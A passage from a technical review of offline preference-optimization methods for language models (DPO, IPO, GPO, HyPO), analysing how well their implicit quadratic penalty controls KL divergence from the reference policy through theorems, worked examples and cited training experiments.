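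If each response instead has its own independent logit (the number that a softmax exponentiates and normalizes), gradient descent on a single pair raises the logit of y_w and lowers that of y_l by the same amount, so the preferred response always gains probability. Pan and colleagues state as a theorem that a gradient step on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a response outside the data. In this softmax model, that response's logit stays the same, but its probability changes with the normalizing sum. Suppose y_w, y_l and a response outside the data, y₃, start with probabilities 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10. With β = 0.1 and raters who choose y_w over y_l 61% of the time, DPO raises the probability of y₃ to 0.35. Pan and colleagues' broader point still holds, because the data contain no information about whether y₃ should gain probability.

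Lower probability for both responses is not always a failure. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, argue that it is what one should want when the data contain only mediocre responses and the model can generalize to better ones. They illustrate this with a softmax policy whose logits are linear in two features:

| | Features | Reward | π_ref | RLHF optimum, β = 1 |
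| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.0001 |
| y₂ | (½, ½) | 5.5 | 0.333 | 0.011 |
| y₃ | (0, 1) | 10 | 0.333 | 0.989 |

The data compare only y₁ and y₂, but because the policy is linear, their margin also determines how y₃ compares with them. DPO correctly shifts probability to y₃, and the probability of y₂ falls even though y₂ is preferred in most pairs. (The table uses reward weights of 1 and 10. The paper prints them in the opposite order, which would make y₁ the best response and contradict the conclusion.) In this policy class, the squared penalty on pairs of y₁ and y₂ is zero only at π_ref, so shared parameters close the gap in coverage here, although they can also open one.

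Song and colleagues also simulated 100 responses with 16 features each and drew 10,000 preference pairs from the first 50 responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the average log probability of preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data.

They then gave each of 500 responses its own parameter and trained DPO on pairs from half of them. The average probability of the other half rose, although the data contained no information about the quality of those responses. Plain gradient descent on softmax logits cannot produce this rise from a uniform start. Each step leaves the sum of the covered logits unchanged, so by convexity the sum of their exponentials cannot fall below its starting value, and the probability of the uncovered responses cannot rise. The simulation must have used a different starting point, parametrization or optimizer,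 so its result is weaker evidence about DPO in general than the linear example.

### Coverage theorems

Song and colleagues prove theorems about when an offline loss can guarantee a good policy. They assume that μ = π_ref, that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that true rewards are bounded. They evaluate a policy π by J(π), the RLHF objective with the true reward r*. Their global coverage condition requires π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ C for every response and every policy under consideration.

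The negative result assumes more than a preference loss can normally achieve, namely that DPO's implicit reward, including the normalizing constant, approximates r* with a mean squared error of at most ε under π_ref. Even then, if global coverage fails, some policy satisfies this condition and has J = −∞.

The proof uses three responses, of which π_ref covers only y₁ and y₂. It starts from the optimal policy and lowers the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ by √ε. Their probabilities shrink by a factor of e^(−√ε/β), and the remainder goes to y₃. Since π_ref(y₃) = 0, the KL divergence is infinite. A small reward error can displace a lot of probability. With √ε = 0.1, y₃ receives 10% when β = 1 and 63% when β = 0.1.

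The IPO result is stronger in one respect, because the bad policy exactly minimizes the population loss. That loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂, so it doesn't constrain the probability of y₃.

The divergence is infinite only if π_ref(y₃) is exactly zero, and a softmax language model gives every response some probability. Song and colleagues also give an example without zeros, for the KL in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref, π_θ). In it, a response has reference probability 1/n⁴ and an implicit reward that is too high by n, so the mean squared error is only 1/n². With n = 10 and β = 0.1, the error is 0.01, but KL(π_ref, π_θ) is about 91 if true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The policy puts almost all its probability on a response that π_ref produces once in 10,000 samples, so the usual KL(π_θ, π_ref) is about 9.2.

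With global coverage, they prove the positive result

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O(C√ε).

The trained policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so its shortfall is at most the difference between the average reward errors under π* and under π_DPO. The error bound applies to responses from π_ref. Under the coverage assumption, it also holds for π* and π_DPO when multiplied by C.

The same technique gives a bound on the KL divergence itself. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a(y) under π_ref is never positive. KL(π_θ, π_ref) is therefore at most the average difference a(y₁) − a(y₂) when y₁ comes from π_θ and y₂ from π_ref. This average is no greater than its root mean square, and changing to pairs from μ gives

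KL(π_θ, π_ref) ≤ √(C_θ·C_ref·E_μ[ρ²]),

where C_θ and C_ref are the largest values of π_θ(y)/μ(y) and π_ref(y)/μ(y). The squared penalty therefore does control the KL divergence if μ covers both policies. In the opening example both constants are infinite. If μ gives y₃ probability 0.01, they are 90 and 10, and the bound is 18.5, about ten times the actual divergence. For a language model that can produce any text, such constants can be astronomically large, which makes both this bound and Song and colleagues' theorem useless as numerical guarantees.

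RLHF needs a weaker condition in their analysis. If the reward model's output always lies between −R′ and R′, the exact RLHF optimum satisfies

KL(π_RLHF, π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

The log ratio of the optimal policy to π_ref is reward/β − log Z, and its average under the optimal policy is the KL divergence from π_ref. Jensen's inequality gives log Z ≥ E₀[reward]/β, where E₀ is the average under π_ref. Two averages of the reward differ by at most 2R′, so the KL divergence is at most 2R′/β, and only policies within this distance of π_ref need coverage. The paper's hybrid algorithm adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO to keep the learned policy close to π_ref.

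The separation between RLHF and DPO depends on assuming bounded rewards only for RLHF. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same three-response example if the learned reward of y₃ could grow without limit. They justify the assumption by noting that developers clip or normalize reward model outputs in practice, while nothing comparable limits β·a(y). The resulting bound on KL divergence may also be generous. It is 20 when R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, and they note that even a bounded divergence can permit exponentially large probability ratios.

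### Loss curvature and the normalizing policy

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse offline losses without using the equivalence to RLHF. Their bound on KL(π*, π), the divergence of the learned policy π from a benchmark policy π*, depends on three design choices: the loss, the data, and the policy in the denominator of the log ratios. They call this policy the base policy and write it as µ, which this report uses for the sampling distribution. The base policy is π_ref in DPO and IPO, and a constant in SLiC-HF and SimPO.

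The analysis assumes that all log probabilities are bounded and that one policy in the class, π*, minimizes the expected loss on every pair at once. The loss must also be "proper", meaning that its best margin depends only on the raters' preference probability, as it does for the logistic and squared losses. Two further assumptions supply the numbers in the bound:

- Curvature: if a policy's loss exceeds the minimum by ε, its mean squared margin error on the data is at most ε/c.
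- Coverage: for every policy in the class, the mean squared error in log probability under π* is at most C times the error under the data. Both errors are measured after subtracting the average error over the data.

The proof first shows that a small excess loss implies small margin errors on the data. Coverage then implies that these errors are also small on responses from π*, which implies a small KL(π*, π).

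The bound requires curvature over the whole range of margins around the benchmark, rather than f″(0). The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the logistic loss has 99% less curvature at z = 6 than at z = 0. If scaled margins reach that far, the same excess loss can correspond to squared errors up to 100 times as large. The truncated quadratic has no curvature above z = 1. Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss outperformed the logistic loss on a summarization task, as this analysis predicts.

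Under the Bradley–Terry model with the logistic loss, the benchmark π* is the base policy multiplied by an exponential in the reward. If the base policy is π_ref, π* is the RLHF optimum. If the base policy is a constant, π* does not depend on π_ref, so there is no reason to expect even a perfectly fitted policy to stay near its starting point. In the reported experiments, dropping the reference policy from the loss made the results slightly but consistently worse.

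The coverage condition fails in the opening example. If raters are indifferent between all three responses, π* equals π_ref. The trained policy then has no margin error on the data but a large error on y₃, so no finite C satisfies the condition. If μ(y₃) were 0.01, C would have to be at least 9.9.

A small KL(π*, π) doesn't guarantee a small KL(π, π_ref). When KL(π*, π) is 0.1, the policy can put 9.5% of its probability on responses that π* never produces. If that 9.5% falls on a response to which π_ref gives a log probability of −200, it adds about 19 to KL(π, π_ref). The assumption of bounded log probabilities limits how large this term can be and excludes the zero probabilities in Song and colleagues' construction.

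### Policies that cannot express the reward

The theorems so far assume that some policy in the class fits the preferences. Gopalan and colleagues drop this assumption and study DPO with unlimited Bradley–Terry data and exact minimization. They show that DPO chooses the implicit reward closest to the true one, measured by the KL divergence between predicted and actual preference probabilities, with each pair of responses weighted by its frequency in the data. If a policy in the class can express the true reward, the frequencies don't matter and DPO recovers the RLHF policy. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

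Their example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can raise y₂, the best response, only by lowering y₁. It starts uniform, at θ = 0, with an average reward of 1. They take β to be large to keep the policy near the reference. The following values are for β = 10:

| Training | θ | π_θ(y₂) | Average reward |
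| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, nearly all pairs y₁–y₃ | 0.100 | 0.301 | 0.968 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs y₁–y₂ | −0.050 | 0.350 | 1.017 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs y₂–y₃ | −0.200 | 0.402 | 1.073 |
| DPO, all pairs equally frequent | −0.043 | 0.348 | 1.015 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 0.351 | 1.018 |

With mostly y₁–y₃ pairs, DPO correctly learns that y₁ beats y₃. It can fit this preference only by increasing θ, which makes y₂ less likely and leaves the policy worse than at the start. Gopalan and colleagues point out that this is more extreme than likelihood displacement, since the policy reverses the order of two responses.

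The failure comes from the linear term, which rewards a change that is right for the pairs in the data but wrong overall. The penalty does capture the movement. On y₁–y₃ pairs, ½ρ² is ½θ² and twice the KL divergence is about ⅔θ², so the two nearly agree. The KL divergence at θ = 0.1 is only 0.003.

The failure also requires unusual pair frequencies. Gopalan and colleagues state in their setup that both responses come from π_ref, but two independent draws from a uniform policy would produce the three pairs equally often. DPO's result is then close to RLHF's, as the table shows. The example is therefore best read as a warning about datasets sampled or filtered in some other way.

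They present the example as proof that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO. Coverage holds in the example because no probability can exceed three times its reference value. The example doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, which also requires an accurate implicit reward. The implicit reward here has a mean squared error of 2, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data. A penalty keeps the offsets uncorrelated, under π_ref, with any achievable change in the policy, so they absorb only the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The ranking fits their theory,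 but accuracy doesn't measure how misspecified the DPO model was or how far any of the models moved from π_ref.

Other analyses also attribute the difference between DPO and RLHF to the limits of their model classes. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that with infinite data and exact optimization, both methods recover the optimal policy if the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains that policy. According to Gopalan and colleagues, the paper also gives an example in which DPO with a log-linear policy never moves from its starting point. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) derives error bounds for both methods with log-linear policies when the true reward is not linear. Both bounds include an approximation error that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

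### Starting from the reference policy

Tang and colleagues respond to their own counterexample by noting that offline training always starts at π_ref, where the two penalties agree, so one may expect better control of the KL divergence than one would from the distant minima alone. This argument answers the Gaussian example well, but it is less convincing when the data has gaps in coverage.

Since both penalties and their gradients are zero at π_ref, what matters for the first steps is how fast the penalties grow. For a small parameter change Δθ,

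½E_μ[ρ²] ≈ ΔθᵀCov_μ(s)Δθ and 2KL(π_θ, π_ref) ≈ ΔθᵀCov_ref(s)Δθ,

where the covariances of the gradient s(y) are over responses from μ and from π_ref. The two expressions are equal if μ = π_ref. If instead μ(y) ≥ π_ref(y)/C for every response, the squared penalty is at least 1/C of twice the KL divergence. Without such a condition, the penalties can disagree arbitrarily close to the starting point. In the one-parameter example where both responses lose probability, the squared penalty is 5% of twice the KL divergence for even the smallest step. In the opening example, a move from (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) to (0.445, 0.445, 0.11) already has a positive KL divergence and no squared penalty.

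Whether training makes such moves depends on the parametrization. With an independent logit for each response, gradient descent can't move the policy from (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) to (0.05, 0.05, 0.90). The logits of y₁ and y₂ would both have to fall relative to that of y₃, but their sum stays fixed, and the probability of y₃ can only decrease. A language model shares its parameters across responses, so this constraint doesn't apply, and a change that increases the margin may also raise or lower both responses' probabilities from the first step.

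Limited training also restricts how far the policy moves from π_ref. Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping as a restriction on the policy class, which for gradient descent is equivalent to bounding the distance between the initial and final parameters. Near π_ref, the KL divergence is at most half the squared distance times the largest eigenvalue of Cov_ref(s). This bound doesn't involve μ, so it also limits movement towards responses outside the data. A small KL divergence after a short run is therefore weak evidence that the quadratic term produced it, unless the experiment also varies β or the loss while keeping the amount of training fixed.

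## Training experiments that measure both penalties

In their 2024 paper, Tang and colleagues recorded both the KL divergence and the squared penalty while training language models, which is the most direct test of whether one tracks the other. The policies were T5 encoder-decoder models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the results describe small models of an older design.

### KL divergence against the squared loss

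Tang and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter model on a public dataset of human preferences between summaries. Each run started at π_ref and used one loss and one value of β throughout. They estimated KL(π_θ, π_ref) and the μ-weighted squared loss, ½E_μ[ρ²], every 2,000 steps, and every 200 steps near the start, when the squared loss changes fastest. Their main plot shows IPO with eight values of β, from 0.001 to 100.

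Under IPO, β largely determines the squared penalty. The loss on a pair is lowest when the margin ρ is 1/β, which makes the squared penalty ½ρ² equal to 1/(2β²), or 0.5 for β = 1 and 50 for β = 0.1. It is an open question whether the KL divergence changes with the squared penalty.

When β is large, the squared loss stays small and the two penalties rise and fall together. When β is small, the squared loss grows quickly and the correlation between the penalties weakens, as it does far from the reference policy in the Gaussian counterexample.

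They mark the region of good correlation with a box and report its limits as powers of ten:

| | Lower limit | Upper limit | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL(π_θ, π_ref) | 10^−0.5 = 0.32 | 10^1.5 = 31.6 | 31.3 | 100 |
| ½E_μ[ρ²] | 10^−1.5 = 0.032 | 10^0.5 = 3.16 | 3.13 | 100 |

They conclude from these limits that KL varies by an order of magnitude more than the squared loss, and that small changes in the squared loss can therefore cause much larger changes in KL. This is true only in absolute terms, because both quantities span a factor of 100 and KL is ten times larger at each end. A constant factor of ten does not cause instability, since a larger β can compensate for it. Instability would require KL to grow proportionally faster than the squared loss.

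Over the whole plot, however, the squared loss varies proportionally more than KL. The axes in the conference version by Tang and colleagues cover about three powers of ten for KL and seven for the squared loss. A likely reason is that KL is an average log ratio, so once log ratios are large, it grows roughly linearly with them, while the squared loss grows with their square.

For pairs drawn from π_ref, the squared penalty is about twice the KL divergence near the reference. In the box, it is about a tenth of the KL, or 5% of twice the KL, if the ends of the two ranges correspond. The factor of 2 can hold even at a KL of 30, which may be too large for the local formula. If the log ratio a of a response drawn from π_ref is normally distributed with variance v, its mean must be −v/2 because E₀[e^a] = 1. The KL divergence is then v/2 and the squared penalty is v, however large v is.

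The data are a more likely cause of the gap. Neither π_ref nor the trained policy generated the summaries in the dataset, so the policy can shift probability towards summaries unlike any of them. Such a shift adds to the KL divergence but may hardly affect the margins. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### What correlation along a run cannot establish

Both penalties are zero at π_ref and grow as the policy moves away from it, so they would correlate during a training run even if the quadratic term had no effect on the KL divergence.

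The earlier one-parameter example makes this concrete. Its three responses have probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^(−2θ) and e^(3θ), and the dataset contains only the first two:

| θ | ½E_μ[ρ²] | KL(π_θ, π_ref) | Squared penalty as share of 2KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.101 | 4.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.364 | 5.5% |

On a logarithmic plot, these points form almost a straight line with a slope of one. Yet the probability that is shifted goes to the response outside the data. The share of about 5% happens to be the same as in the T5 experiment. The correlation therefore can't rule out that the T5 model behaved the same way, though this doesn't prove that it did.

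Comparing runs with different values of β only partly isolates the effect of the quadratic term. A larger β strengthens that term relative to the linear one, but it also changes the linear term's weight and the margin at which each loss levels off. To isolate the effect fully, an experimenter would have to vary the quadratic term while keeping the linear term, the data and the number of steps fixed, for example by adding an explicit penalty.

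### Win rate under an 11-billion-parameter judge

The second experiment also measures response quality. It follows a design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which uses a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labels the data used to train a second reward model, and a policy is then optimized against that second model. The gold model's score shows when further optimization stops improving the policy's responses.

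Tang and colleagues adapted this to offline training. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model, relabelled the summarization dataset with it, and trained policies on the new labels with all six losses. They then used the preference model to compare each policy's summaries with those of a "golden policy", which they had trained online against the same model. They used nine values of β between 0.01 and 100 and two learning rates, and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps.

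For every loss, the win rate rises with KL and then falls. The peaks have similar heights and occur at similar KL values. For the logistic loss, β = 0.01 easily takes the policy past the peak, while β = 100 keeps it too close to the reference to reach the peak. All win rates in the plots are low, at about 14% or less.

The experiment isn't precise enough to rank the losses by peak win rate. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts from the training set. If every comparison counts as a win or a loss, the standard error at a win rate of 12% is 2 percentage points. Tang and colleagues warn that the slight lead of the exponential loss may not be statistically significant.

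The points for different values of β fall on a single curve, so a short run with a small β can reach about the same KL and win rate as a longer run with a larger β. This is useful for tuning, but it is also evidence that early stopping can provide some of the regularization that one might otherwise attribute to the quadratic term.

In a third experiment, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and asked PaLM 2, a Google language model, to judge 2,000 pairs of summaries. All six losses did best against π_ref with β between about 0.1 and 1. When the losses were compared head-to-head at β = 0.1, win rates were between 46% and 53%. One of the widest gaps was between the squared and truncated quadratic losses, at 53% to 46%. These two losses are the same function up to z = 1, which is a margin of 10 at this β. Either the pairs beyond that margin caused the gap, or single training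 runs vary by about as much as any two losses differ.

### Conflicting details in the GPO paper

Tang and colleagues give three different values for the best β with the logistic loss. In the experiment with the 11-billion-parameter judge, they put it at about 1 when they discuss that loss alone and at about 10 when they compare all six losses. These values may differ because the second is based on the 90th percentile of win rates during training, while they give no precise criterion for the first. The third value, a range of 0.1 to 1, comes from the PaLM 2 experiment, which used different labels, a different judge and a different opponent.

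The amount of training is also unclear, as is the model size in one experiment. The main text gives 20,000 steps. An appendix gives 200,000 for the 700-million-parameter models, but also gives a total of 20,000 for the evaluations. Another appendix describes the policies in the judge experiment as "Large" models with 110 million parameters, but elsewhere the paper uses "large-sized" for 700 million. The number of steps matters most, because a loss with no finite optimum keeps increasing the margin for as long as training lasts.

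### Measured KL and the curvature ratio

Tang and colleagues also plotted the median KL during training against β for each loss. If κ determined the strength of regularization, then at a given β, policies trained with the squared, truncated quadratic and exponential losses (κ = 1) would stay closest to the reference, followed by those trained with the logistic and Savage losses (κ = ½), and then those trained with the hinge loss (κ = 0).

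At large β, the squared and truncated quadratic losses have the lowest KL, as expected. But two of the six losses don't fit the expected pattern, since the exponential loss groups with the logistic and Savage losses and the hinge loss falls in the middle.

The tails of the losses explain most of this. The table gives two calculations for a single pair. In the first, raters are unanimous and plain gradient descent runs until β²t = 100, where t is training time. In the second, 90% of raters agree and training reaches the optimum.

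| Loss | κ | z at β²t = 100, unanimous raters | Best z, 90% agreement | Measured KL at large β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | low |
| Truncated quadratic | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | low |
| Hinge | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | middle |
| Exponential | 1 | 4.62 | 1.10 | high |
| Savage | ½ | 2.83 | 2.20 | high |
| Logistic | ½ | 4.57 | 2.20 | high |

The exponential and logistic losses have different curvature at zero but almost the same tail, with slopes of −0.0183 and −0.0180 at z = 4. With a large β, most pairs soon leave the region around zero, after which both losses increase the margin at nearly the same rate.

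The hinge loss stops at z = 1 whether or not raters agree, while the squared loss settles at a lower margin when they disagree. This would put the hinge loss in the middle, as in the experiment. The preference model may label any one pair consistently, but similar pairs with opposite labels would have much the same effect as disagreement among raters.

These calculations leave out much of the actual training, including the optimizer Tang and colleagues used, Adafactor, which rescales gradients, and the fact that a language model trains on many pairs at once. The first calculation also puts the Savage loss well below the logistic loss, but Tang and colleagues did not find that gap.

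At small β, they found little difference between the losses, which they attribute to the weak correlation between the squared penalty and KL when regularization is weak. The expansion gives a simpler explanation. With β = 0.01 and a margin of 20, z is only 0.2, and the quadratic term is 5% of the linear term for the logistic loss and 10% for the squared loss. All six losses are then nearly linear, and Adafactor removes most of the difference in their slopes. So κ has little effect at small β because z stays small, and at large β the tails of the losses dominate. A clean test of κ would need runs at intermediate β, with matched values of κβ.

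The best values of β support the same conclusion. If each loss worked best at the same κβ, the best β for the logistic loss would be twice that for the squared loss, and the exponential and squared losses would have the same best β. Tang and colleagues instead report a best β of about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others. Differences in the losses' tails can produce a gap this large. In the earlier single-pair calculation at t = 10,000, DPO needed β = 10 to hold the margin to 1.4, whereas with IPO at β = 1 the margin never exceeds 1.

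### Over-optimization in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) repeated part of this work on a larger scale. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset for 256 held-out prompts. They measured KL but not the squared loss, so their results are evidence of how β and the choice of loss affect KL, but not of how well the two penalties match.

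The win rate again rose and then fell as KL grew. In many runs with a small β, it peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data, and then quality declined while KL kept rising. Gemma 2 2B, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, showed a similar pattern with DPO and the hinge loss.

At the same β, IPO ended at lower KL than the other two losses, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model it showed little or no over-optimization. This agrees with the GPO experiment on the squared loss. DPO and the hinge loss performed alike in that model, which is a second case in which κ gives the wrong prediction for the hinge loss, since κ = 0 would imply a clear difference from DPO. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL and began to deteriorate almost at once, a difference that no property of f alone can explain.

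To describe the curve, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to online reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(c₁ − c₂·log d), where d = √KL(π_θ, π_ref).

They used the win rate as R and fitted the constants c₁ and c₂. The curve peaks at d = exp(c₁/c₂ − 1). Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as this formula, so the data don't clearly favor either one.

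Among models of the same size, neither the offline loss nor accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) attributes the loss's failure to changes that improve the ranking of two responses in the data while moving probability to worse responses outside the data, which can lower both the DPO loss and the win rate. A lower DPO loss also need not mean a smaller divergence from the reference.

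Rafailov and colleagues showed such a shift in a small decision tree with three choices at each node. They first trained a recurrent network to imitate three paths through the tree, then trained it with each of the three losses on a single preference between two of those paths. All three moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, at every β they tried. The results varied a lot between repetitions, and the researchers deliberately used only one preference to exaggerate the problem.

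### KL on dataset responses

*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) tracks a "KL" for DPO and three variants on the preferred responses of a held-out set, rather than averaging over the policy's own responses. This measures how far the model has moved on text like the training data, but it can miss probability that moves to other kinds of responses, where the squared penalty and the KL penalty differ most. In the earlier example where μ covers two of three responses, the average log ratio over the dataset is −2.20, while the true KL divergence is 1.76.

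Rafailov and colleagues also plot win rates against the average log ratio of preferred responses, which they treat as an estimate of −KL(π_ref, π_θ), the divergence in the other direction. This estimate assumes that the preferred responses resemble samples from π_ref, which is plausible if the reference model was trained on them. In this plot too, the win rate first rises and then falls as the preferred responses lose probability.

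*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the Anthropic data to compare DPO, TR-DPO and a new method, ε-DPO, at several values of β. TR-DPO, which updates the reference policy during training, ended with higher KL than the other two and performed worse than ε-DPO at equal KL. The expansion gives a reason to expect the higher KL, since each update moves the point of zero margin and the quadratic term pulls towards the new reference instead of the original one.

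### When a smaller β gives a smaller KL

The experiments so far fit the usual rule that a larger β keeps the policy closer to its reference. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found an exception at very small β. He trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with DPO on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. He used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and plain stochastic gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. Averaged over five seeds, the final KL was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, which fits the rule. But at values of β smaller than 0.002, the policy barely moved.

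The linear term explains the exception. Its coefficient in the expansion is |f′(0)|β, so a smaller β also weakens the push towards preferred responses. At the first step, the measured gradients were proportional to β to within about 2%. Kruzhilov models the end of training as the point where the slope of the loss with respect to the margin, βσ(−βρ), falls to a threshold τ. Solving for the margin gives

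ρ = (1/β)·log(β/τ − 1) if β > 2τ.

When β is below 2τ, the slope starts below the threshold and the policy doesn't move. The margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and declines as β increases further. With Kruzhilov's estimate of τ ≈ 0.0006 for these runs, the policy should barely move below β = 0.0012, and the peak should be near β = 0.0028. By the same formula, the margin at β = 0.002 is about 1.5 times the margin at β = 0.01, matching the ratio of the measured KL values. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because he estimated τ from a sweep under the same training settings.

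DPO runs usually use a β of 0.03 to 0.1, well above this peak, so the ordinary rule should hold for them. Most developers also use adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradient and hide much of the effect, although the same slowdown appeared with AdamW at very small β. The GPO experiments also used an adaptive optimizer, which may be why they showed no reversal.

Kruzhilov also found that runs with similar DPO losses can differ greatly in KL, because the loss depends on the margin ρ only through βρ. Two runs on UltraFeedback, with β = 0.01 and β = 0.02 and learning rates chosen to compensate, had nearly identical validation losses. Their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 percentage points. The similar losses suggest similar values of βρ, and therefore margins that differ by a factor of about 2. The measured KL ratio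 lies between the 2 expected if KL grew linearly with the margin and the 4 expected if it grew with the square. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs differed in KL by a factor of about 10. Across his sweeps, KL and the average margin mostly moved together, but he does not claim a general law connecting them.

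## Experiments that change the data or add a penalty

If the quadratic term restrains the policy poorly because it averages over the dataset's responses instead of the policy's own, then adding a KL penalty, computed on the policy's responses, to the offline loss should help. So should replacing the dataset's pairs with new ones from the policy. Adding the penalty is the cleaner test because it leaves the preference data unchanged.

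### DPO with a KL term on fresh samples

Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which minimizes

E_μ[−log σ(βρ)] + λ·KL(π_θ, π_ref).

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss on the dataset. The second uses unlabeled responses that the current policy generates to the dataset's prompts. The program multiplies each response's log ratio, held constant, by the gradient of its log probability. The expected value of this product is E[a(y)s(y)], the correct KL gradient.

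Song and colleagues derive this loss from the problem of minimizing the DPO loss subject to KL(π_θ, π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β. RLHF satisfies this bound when learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′. They prove a guarantee for the constrained problem that requires coverage only of policies within the same KL bound. In practice R′ is unknown, so they set λ by hand, and a fixed λ doesn't enforce the bound.

To reduce noise, HyPO samples two responses per prompt and subtracts each one's log ratio from the other's, which gives the two-sample VarGrad estimator. HyPO therefore adds a squared penalty like the one in DPO's expansion, but on newly sampled pairs.

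The main experiment used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and one pass over 92,900 pairs of summaries from the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts. DPO and HyPO both used β = 0.05, and HyPO used λ = 0.0001. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries per run. The table gives means over three seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Method | KL(π_θ, π_ref) | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
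| 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 (1.3) | 42.2% (2.5) |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 (2.3) | 46.4% (2.4) |
| 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 (3.1) | 44.4% (0.4) |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 (4.2) | 50.5% (1.9) |

The penalty reduced KL by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one. The fresh responses have no labels, so the reduction can't come from new preference information.

If DPO's pairs were on-policy, its quadratic term would act like a KL penalty with coefficient 2f″(0)β², which is 0.00125 in this experiment. HyPO's λ is 8% of that. Near the reference, KL is inversely proportional to the square of the total coefficient, so adding 8% should reduce KL by about 14%, or by 26% if the program sums over the two samples instead of averaging them. The measured reductions are larger, which suggests that DPO's quadratic term restrained the policy much less than a KL penalty with coefficient 0.00125 would.

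The shortfall may have occurred because the dataset's pairs miss the responses to which probability moved, or because the scaled margins grew so large that the logistic loss lost its curvature. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The policies were far from π_ref. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a KL of 69 is at least 1.3 per token.

The win rates are harder to interpret. HyPO's win rate is higher than DPO's by about two standard errors for the smaller model, and the gain is clearer for the larger one. But quality often falls once KL passes its best value, so a larger β or a shorter run might also have raised DPO's win rate. Song and colleagues list only one β for DPO, so their results show that the penalty reduces KL at that setting, but they don't show that HyPO beats DPO at equal KL.

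They also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model for five epochs and measured KL on 300 validation examples. HyPO limited the drift better than DPO, as expected from a penalty that doesn't flatten at large margins.

In a further experiment, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | MT-Bench average |
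| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 26.0 | 25.3 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 28.4 | 30.9 | 7.75 |
| HyPO | 30.7 | 32.2 | 8.09 |

These gains can't be credited to KL control alone, because HyPO also penalized length here. It added 0.02 per token to each response's log ratio, or 10 for a response of 500 tokens. Song and colleagues don't report the KL for these models. Sampling made training slower, at 18 hours per epoch compared with 3 for DPO.

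An explicit penalty can also make the policy fit the raters' preferences less well, an effect these benchmarks don't isolate. Take the earlier one-parameter policy whose probabilities are proportional to e^(−θ), e^(−2θ) and e^(3θ), with raters choosing the first response over the second 60% of the time. With β = 1, DPO raises the probability of the third response, which no rater has seen, from 0.33 to 0.75. Adding a KL penalty with λ = 0.5 holds that probability to 0.37 and reduces the KL divergence from 0.372 to 0.003. But the policy then represents only a 51% preference for the first response over the second, because it can't fit the raters' choices without also moving probability to the unseen response.

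### Where the KL estimate goes

HyPO's penalty works only because the program differentiates it correctly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tests what happens when a penalty is differentiated incorrectly. Its experiments use reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers rather than offline preference pairs, so the results bear on how to implement an explicit penalty, not on DPO itself.

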